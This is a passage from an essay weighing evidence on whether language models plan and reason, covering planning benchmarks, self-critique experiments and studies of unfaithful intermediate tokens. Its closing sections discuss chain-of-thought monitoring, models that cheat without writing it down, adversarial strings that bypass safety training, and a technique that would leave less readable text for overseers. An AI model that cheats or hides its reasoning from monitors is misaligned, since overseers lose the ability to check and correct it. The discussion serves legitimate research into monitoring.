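Some of Gemini's successes may also have needed little searching. In Blocksworld, it often put every block on the table and then built the goal from the bottom up. This method always works, and the hard part is keeping track of hundreds of blocks accurately. Sokoban has no comparable recipe, because one push can permanently block the way. Gemini solved a third of the Sokoban tasks, and only one fewer when the names were changed. That result is well below the best planner's, but it is hard to explain by a recipe tied to familiar words.

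### Failures that remain

PlanBench results now vary widely between models. In an update to their 2025 study, *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues tested two newer models on Mystery Blocksworld without a planner. Gemini 3 Flash scored 97.0% and GPT-5.4 scored 33.3%. Another language model, GPT-5-mini, graded each plan against a reference answer, and repeated grading changed GPT-5.4's score by up to six points, too little to explain the gap. GPT-5.4 is newer than GPT-5-mini but averaged about 28% on the study's four PlanBench sets, against 76.6% for GPT-5-mini, so its low score may reflect how it was set up. The Mystery vocabulary could have been in Gemini's training data, so the new random names that Corrêa and colleagues used are a better test.

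Reasoning models still struggle with long plans, sometimes even in simple settings. In *SokoBench*, Monti, Nicolini and colleagues (2026) reduced Sokoban to a straight corridor with one box, where the player only has to move in the same direction the right number of times. Accuracy for R1, GPT-5-mini and GPT-oss 120B fell steadily once the solution took more than about 25 moves. Monti and colleagues attribute most of the errors to miscounting, which becomes more likely with each extra square. The paper also suggests "a fundamental constraint on forward planning capacity," though a corridor offers nothing to plan. Giving GPT-5-mini a classical planner helped only modestly, because the model often gave the planner the wrong map.

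The limit also does not hold for every model. La Malfa and colleagues report scores of 76% for Gemini 3 Flash and 34% for GPT-5 on corridors of 90 to 100 squares, with neither model using a planner.

Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, regardless of length, but they say classical planners are still decisively better than reasoning models at finding the shortest one. Planners also need far less computing power. They typically solved these tasks within seconds on a single processor core, while R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of GPU memory to run.

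The best-known argument about long problems began in June 2025, when Apple researchers published "The Illusion of Thinking." They tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing size and reported that accuracy collapsed beyond a certain point. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* that Anthropic's Claude got less than 80% right with seven discs and almost nothing right with eight. He credited Kambhampati as perhaps the first to show this sort of failure in a reasoning model, with the o1 tests. Iman Mirzadeh, who co-led the Apple research, told Marcus that giving the models the solution algorithm hadn't helped.

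Small slips don't explain a drop that sharp. Seven discs take at least 127 moves and eight take 255, so a model that made independent slips and got 80% right with seven discs should still get about 64% right with eight. Sébastien Bubeck, who wrote the "sparks" paper and now works at OpenAI, told Quanta Magazine that the cause of the drop was a quirk of training in models that are now obsolete, and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem.

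Later tests have mostly weakened the Apple result. La Malfa and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini solved 73% of their Tower of Hanoi problems unaided. Monti and colleagues saw a similar fall in accuracy in their corridors, but their models wrote more as the corridors got longer, whereas Apple had reported a drop in effort on the hardest problems.

Marcus acknowledged that plenty of people fail with eight discs too. He replied that people invented computers for such tasks, and that a machine worth calling AGI should be at least as reliable as a computer. Reliability is a reasonable thing to want from AGI, but a person who loses track at move 200 has still been reasoning. Kambhampati was milder, telling Marcus that reasoning models learn to approximate the way an algorithm unfolds, over longer and longer stretches, and that their failure to learn the algorithm itself need not rule out using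 them. He later told Quanta Magazine that Apple had found the models' inference horizon, and that newer models seemed to have pushed it further out, though unevenly. A horizon describes the results better than "illusion" does. But if training can keep moving the horizon, a failure at any given length is weak evidence of what the next model will do.

### A counterexample nobody had written

All these puzzles have known solution methods, so a sceptic can always suspect that a model has seen something close enough. An open mathematical problem has no existing solution to retrieve. The unit distance problem is to find the maximum number of pairs among *n* points on a plane that can be exactly one unit apart. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős conjectured that this number grows only slightly faster than *n*. OpenAI announced on 20 May 2026 that an internal model had found a counterexample, according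 to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*.

OpenAI describes it as a general-purpose reasoning model that was neither trained specifically for mathematics nor set up to search through proof strategies. This matters because Kambhampati attributes part of the recent progress to ordinary software that checks a model's output. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, for example, relies on the proof checker Lean, so its successes fit the LLM-Modulo pattern. When Quanta Magazine asked Bubeck whether OpenAI's model had used Lean, he replied that people don't use Lean when they reason.

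The model can't have retrieved the proof, so it could only have retrieved parts of it. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* gives this view some support, reporting that the mathematical tools were not new, though their use on this problem apparently was. But a great deal of human mathematics also applies known tools to new problems. And a long proof fails if one step is wrong, so something had to make the parts fit together. In 2023 Kambhampati granted that LLMs could supply the parts of a plan but denied that they could fit them together. The counterexample is strong evidence that at least one model now can.

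It is less clear how often it can do this. OpenAI had given the model a collection of Erdős's problems, and if it produced many bad proofs along with the good one, the people who sorted them were acting as the external verifier. The problem may also have suited a machine. Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told Scientific American that AIs can keep going "for longer and in more treacherous waters" than mathematicians. Several experts thought a proof that Erdős was right would have been mathematically richer. Even so, the Fields medallist Tim Gowers called the result a milestone, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI's math breakthrough played to AI's strengths*.

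When Quanta Magazine asked Kambhampati about the result, he said, "We are in wondrous times." He accepts that reasoning models work but objects to the explanations people give. His own explanation accounts for why the models have improved so much in mathematics and programming, where a program can often check the answers used in training. But no training set could have contained the answer to the unit distance problem, because nobody had solved it. The model must have applied something it learned from the problems it practised on, and "retrieval" is a poor name for that.

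## Whether written-out steps and self-checks are reasoning

People who think language models reason often cite how the models work as well as their scores. The models do better when someone asks them to try again or when they write out their steps, and reasoning models produce pages of text that looks like thinking. Kambhampati accepts that all of this can raise accuracy but denies that any of it is good evidence of reasoning.

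### Clever Hans and self-critique

Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that seemed to do sums, tapping out the answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse was responding to small changes in the questioner's posture as the taps reached the right number. When the questioner didn't know the answer, Hans usually got it wrong. Kambhampati thinks much the same happens when a person keeps prompting an LLM until it solves a problem. The person recognises wrong answers, asks again and stops at a right one, often without meaning to steer the model, which may only have been guessing.

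One way to test this is to have the model, rather than a person, check its answers. Many researchers expected that to work, because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. In graph colouring, for example, the task is to colour points so that no two linked points share a colour. A valid colouring can be hard to find, but checking one only requires looking at each link. Kambhampati's group replied that this difference in difficulty matters to a program that computes its answers, but not to a system that retrieves them.

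Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning Tasks*, ran the test on GPT-4. It proposed an answer, and a separate prompt asked it to check that answer. If it found fault, its criticism and all its earlier attempts went into the next request, for up to 15 rounds. In other versions an external verifier did the checking, or GPT-4 got the same question 15 times with no feedback and the verifier picked out a correct answer if there was one. Each score is out of 100 problems:

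| Task | One attempt | GPT-4 checks itself | Verifier, right or wrong only | Verifier, first error named | 15 tries, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | 28 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 40 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 68 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 9 |

The last column supports the comparison with Clever Hans. GPT-4 received no hints, yet its score rose on every task, because a program that could recognise correct answers chose among GPT-4's guesses.

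GPT-4 checked its own answers poorly on two of the tasks, rejecting 113 of 118 correct colourings and 100 of 103 correct Mystery plans. Its verdicts on colourings were right 72.4% of the time, but a checker that rejected everything would have been right 76.4% of the time. In the Game of 24, it sometimes calculated that an expression equalled 24 and still marked it wrong.

Stechly and colleagues describe the effect of self-critique as a collapse, but this fits only graph colouring. Self-critique lowered the score by two problems in the Game of 24 and four in Mystery Blocksworld, and it helped on ordinary Blocksworld. Their claim that the content of the feedback made little difference doesn't hold for Blocksworld either. GPT-4 produced 87 correct plans there when the verifier named the first error, compared with 60 when it reported only whether the plan was correct, so the model could use good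 criticism even if it couldn't reliably write it.

Kambhampati had posted a Twitter thread about early versions of these experiments in October 2023. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote that anyone who thought auto-regressive LLMs were close to human-level AI "must" read it. (Auto-regressive models generate text one token at a time, each based on the tokens before it.) He added that their limits in reasoning and planning "will not be fixed by making them bigger" or by training them on more data. This conclusion goes well beyond the experiments, which tested one model and so could not show what a larger or better-trained one would do. Kambhampati (2023) replied to objections to the thread in a follow-up post on 23 October.

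Later models did much better. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025), Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro criticise and revise its own plans up to ten times, without an external verifier. On PlanBench's Blocksworld problems, its accuracy rose from 49.8% to 89.3% when it took a majority vote over five critiques of each plan. With feedback from a real validator, it reached 91.5%. On Mystery Blocksworld, self-critique raised its accuracy from 22.3% to 37.8%. With one critique of each plan instead of five, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 68.0% to 89.5% on the ordinary Blocksworld problems, and GPT-4o from 42.8% to 64.2%.

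These results conflict with the earlier ones less than the two papers' abstracts suggest. GPT-4 had also improved on Blocksworld by checking itself, and Bohnet and colleagues didn't test graph colouring or the Game of 24. They used newer models and gave them 16 solved examples. Above all, their critique prompt included the rules of the domain and instructions to look up each action's preconditions, check them, and then write out the resulting state.

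The self-critique procedure mattered a great deal. On problems with up to seven blocks, self-critique with the full prompt raised Gemini's accuracy from 55.7% to 79.5%. Final accuracy was 74.4% when the prompt left out the rules, and 64.0% when it also left out the numbered steps. When the prompt asked only for a check by "chain-of-thought," final accuracy was 57.5%, hardly better than Gemini's initial 56.1%.

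Kambhampati could fairly say that people had supplied the method, but Gemini carried out the checks itself, with some success even on the Mystery problems. Nobody who knew the answer to a particular problem was steering the model, so this is not a Clever Hans effect. GPT-4's failure at self-critique in 2023, with the prompts it received, doesn't generalise to all LLMs.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect success to depend on the task. In *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans*, Sarrof, Du and colleagues (2026) proved that transformers, the type of network behind LLMs, can learn to verify long plans from short ones in domains where every listed effect of an action changes something. In such a domain, a fact that starts out false is true whenever actions have added it more often than they have removed it, so the model only has to count. Blocksworld meets this condition. If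 an action can add a fact that is already true, counting no longer works, because the model has to find the last action that affected the fact. The proofs describe idealised training and don't show that any particular LLM has learned to do this, but they rule out the claim that transformers can't check plans at all.

### Examples that stop helping

Another hope was that a model could learn a general procedure from worked examples. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati tested this in "Chain of Thoughtlessness" (2024), using Blocksworld problems with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. A procedure for building a tower of three blocks also works for ten, so a model that had learned it from the examples should have been able to build taller towers.

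The examples showed methods ranging from one for any planning problem to one for a very narrow class of stacking problems. Accuracy improved substantially only when the examples closely matched the problem. Even then, the benefit faded quickly once the goal tower was taller than those in the examples. The group found similar failures on longer versions of tasks from earlier papers that had reported success with step-by-step prompts.

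Accumulated errors could explain some of the decline on taller towers, but not why the general examples helped so little. The most likely explanation is that these two models were adapting the examples they had seen.

Newer models don't depend on examples in this way. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved most of Corrêa and colleagues' Blocksworld tasks when given examples only from other domains, so it must have learned the procedure in training. Kambhampati's point about what models can learn from prompts still holds, but it is no longer a reason to doubt what they can do.

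### What the intermediate tokens are for

"Chain of thought" originally meant the worked steps a person put in a prompt. People now use it for the text a reasoning model writes before its answer, and Kambhampati objects to the name. In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) argue that calling this text "thinking" is wishful, has little evidence behind it and gives users false confidence.

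One paper they criticise is DeepSeek's report on R1, which celebrated an "aha moment" in the model's output. A person who says "aha" has usually just realised something. Kambhampati and colleagues argue that when R1 outputs the word, the only thing that changes for the next step is its input, which now includes that token.

They also list the "sparks" paper by Bubeck and colleagues among works that describe models as thinking before they answer. That paper predates reasoning models, but Bubeck has since made a stronger claim, telling Quanta Magazine that in OpenAI's work on the unit distance problem, "the model is reasoning like a human would," and that anyone could look at the chain of thought. But the magazine noted that OpenAI released a summary that two experts had rewritten with the help of another OpenAI model. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all keep the raw tokens private, so outsiders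 can't check Bubeck's description against them.

Kambhampati's group doesn't deny that the tokens help. Its tentative explanation is that they work as additions to the prompt. For a task *T*, there may be some extra text *A* that makes a correct answer more likely:

P(correct answer | *T* + *A*) > P(correct answer | *T*)

Training teaches the model to write such text for itself. The inequality doesn't require *A* to make sense to a reader, and people have found nonsense strings that get models to ignore their safety training when added to a prompt. In the July 2026 Quanta essay, Kambhampati compared the process to mumbling to jog one's memory, where the exact words hardly matter.

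### The maze experiment

The main evidence comes from Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues' *Beyond Semantics* (2025). It is very hard to judge whether pages of English amount to valid reasoning, so they trained small models on a task where a program could check every step.

The task was to find a path through a maze on a 30 × 30 grid. A standard search algorithm called A* first solved each maze. A* keeps a list of cells it could explore next and always takes the one with the lowest *f* = *g* + *h*, where *g* is the distance travelled from the start and *h* is an estimate of the distance left. Each time it added a cell to the list or finished with one, it printed a line, and these lines formed the trace.

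The group then trained a model of about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each with its trace and the correct path. Given a new maze, the model wrote a trace and then a path. A checker replayed the trace and rejected it if any step broke the rules of A*, for example by entering a wall, or if the trace led to a different path from the one the model gave.

On new mazes of the kind it had trained on, the model found a correct path 79.9% of the time, and 97.7% of those paths came with a valid trace. Valmeekam and colleagues stress that the second figure isn't 100%, but that is a strict standard, since one bad step among hundreds makes a trace invalid. The link between correct paths and valid traces did weaken on harder problems. In a separate run with less training data, the model solved only 16.2% of the hardest mazes, and barely half of those solutions had valid traces.

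Next, the group shuffled the traces. Every maze kept its correct path but got the trace from some other maze. Models trained on this data wrote traces that were never valid for the maze in front of them, and they did as well as the original models or better on most tests:

| Training mazes | Test mazes | No traces | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | Without loops | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
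| Without loops | Caves | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| With loops | With loops | not given | 56.2% | 89.1% |
| With loops | Caves | not given | 62.1% | 95.4% |
| With loops | Without loops | not given | 40.8% | 45.8% |

When the group swapped only some of the traces, accuracy fell, then recovered as the share of swapped traces approached 100%. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that the consistency of the traces matters more than their meaning.

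Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct paths raised accuracy on most tests, whichever traces the model had trained on. Among models trained on loop-free mazes, the swapped-trace model reached 99.5% on new loop-free mazes, compared with 89.6% for the correct-trace model. Among models trained on mazes with loops, the swapped-trace model's lead on mazes with loops shrank from 33 percentage points to 9. Rewarding correct answers evidently does not keep the traces valid. For the model trained on mazes with loops and correct traces, accuracy on loop-free mazes rose from 40.8% to 63.7%, while the share of its correct paths with valid traces fell from 89.0% to 52.1%.

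The experiment is also evidence against treating the length of a trace as a measure of effort. A model trained on complicated mazes solved only 5 of 100 grids with no walls between start and goal, and often generated text until it reached its length limit. Other researchers have reported that reasoning models use more tokens on problems that people find harder, but critics dispute this.

The swapped traces are strong evidence that a trace can help a model without describing how it found its answer, but they aren't evidence that the model can't plan. A path through a maze is a plan, and the model trained on swapped traces found valid paths through mazes it had never seen. Its skill was narrow, as the 11.7% on caves shows, but it solved nearly every maze of the familiar kind even though its written steps were about a different maze. People can also solve a problem and then give a wrong account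 of how they did it.

The results are also in tension with a comment Kambhampati made to Quanta Magazine. He doubted that an LLM would describe its reasoning step by step before answering, because that is "a much harder task than just guessing the solution." In his group's experiment, the model trained on correct traces produced both a valid trace and a correct path for about 78% of loop-free mazes, while the model trained to give the path directly produced a correct path for 10%. Writing out the search was easier to learn, at least when the training data contained the steps.

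### Do small models tell us about large ones?

Unlike R1 or GPT-5, a model trained only on mazes has tokens with no meaning beyond the mazes. A frontier model starts from a vast amount of human writing in which "therefore" usually does introduce a conclusion, and it may draw on that when it processes its own output. The swapped-trace models were also trained on data in which the trace was useless as a guide to the path, so training favored ignoring its content. The experiment shows that the benefit doesn't require meaningful steps, but a model trained on sensible steps may still use them.

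Kambhampati's group has some evidence from larger models. Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on the mazes, with largely similar results. In another study by the group, Llama and Qwen models trained on wrong steps and right answers did better at question answering than models trained on right steps. These models had learned ordinary language first, which answers part of the objection. But the group again chose the steps, whereas a reasoning model develops its own during reinforcement learning.

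Researchers outside Kambhampati's group have reached similar conclusions about faithfulness. Quanta Magazine describes a study of open reasoning models in which 30% to 60% of the steps had "minimal causal impact" on the answers to mathematics questions, though many other steps did affect the answers. Pavel Izmailov, who worked on Anthropic's first reasoning models, told the magazine he doubted that reinforcement learning encourages faithful chains of thought. Every researcher the magazine interviewed accepted that negative results from smaller open models may not carry over to the newest ones.

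In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) argue that the tokens can help a model reach its answer even when a reader would misunderstand them. They imagine someone solving a problem on a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds. In each interval, the solver can read the board and add one word. Whatever the solver needs later has to go on the board, but it could be in a private code, and most of the thinking would never appear there.

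Each pass through an LLM's network does a limited amount of computation and adds one token, and the next pass starts from the text alone. Levy and colleagues illustrate this with a program that computes the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. The program needs the earlier numbers to calculate 42, but a reader can't tell from them how it did the calculation. The program could also add ten to every number it wrote down and subtract ten when reading it back, and it would work just as well, though the list would look wrong to anyone else.

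This account agrees with Kambhampati that the text isn't a reliable explanation, but it treats the tokens as part of a computation that can be genuine reasoning. His comparison with mumbling suggests that the tokens matter less. The maze results don't settle which view is closer to the truth, because a model trained on swapped traces might have encoded useful information in its irrelevant steps or just benefited from the extra computation. A 2024 study from New York University found that strings of dots could sometimes replace a readable chain of thought, so extra computation can help by itself. A long proof is harder to explain this way, because later steps depend on particular earlier results that the model has to store somewhere.

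### Traces and trust

Intermediate tokens can mislead the people who read them. Kambhampati and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which participants saw answers they could not check. Showing the intermediate tokens, or a summary of them, made people more likely to accept the answer, whether or not it was right. In an earlier study by the group, R1's long traces were the most useful for training another model, but people rated them the hardest to follow.

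These findings support the group's advice to verify the answer rather than judge it by the trace. They aren't evidence about whether the model reasoned, because a person's fluent explanation can also make a wrong answer convincing.

The group applies the same advice to safety. Some researchers want developers to keep intermediate tokens readable so that people can monitor models for misbehaviour. Kambhampati and colleagues call it unwise to rely on this without better evidence that the tokens correspond to what the model computes. Their caution is justified if developers treat a clean trace as proof that a model is safe. But incomplete monitoring can still be useful, since a trace that sets out a plan to cheat is worth investigating even if other models cheat without writing anything down.

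Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch story on reporting by The Information that OpenAI planned to use a technique called "recurrent depth" in its Astra model, which would let the model work outside the usual sequential thinking. Kambhampati's group had already argued that models might do better if their intermediate tokens didn't have to be words. A model that works this way could get better at planning while producing less text that people could use to monitor how it plans.
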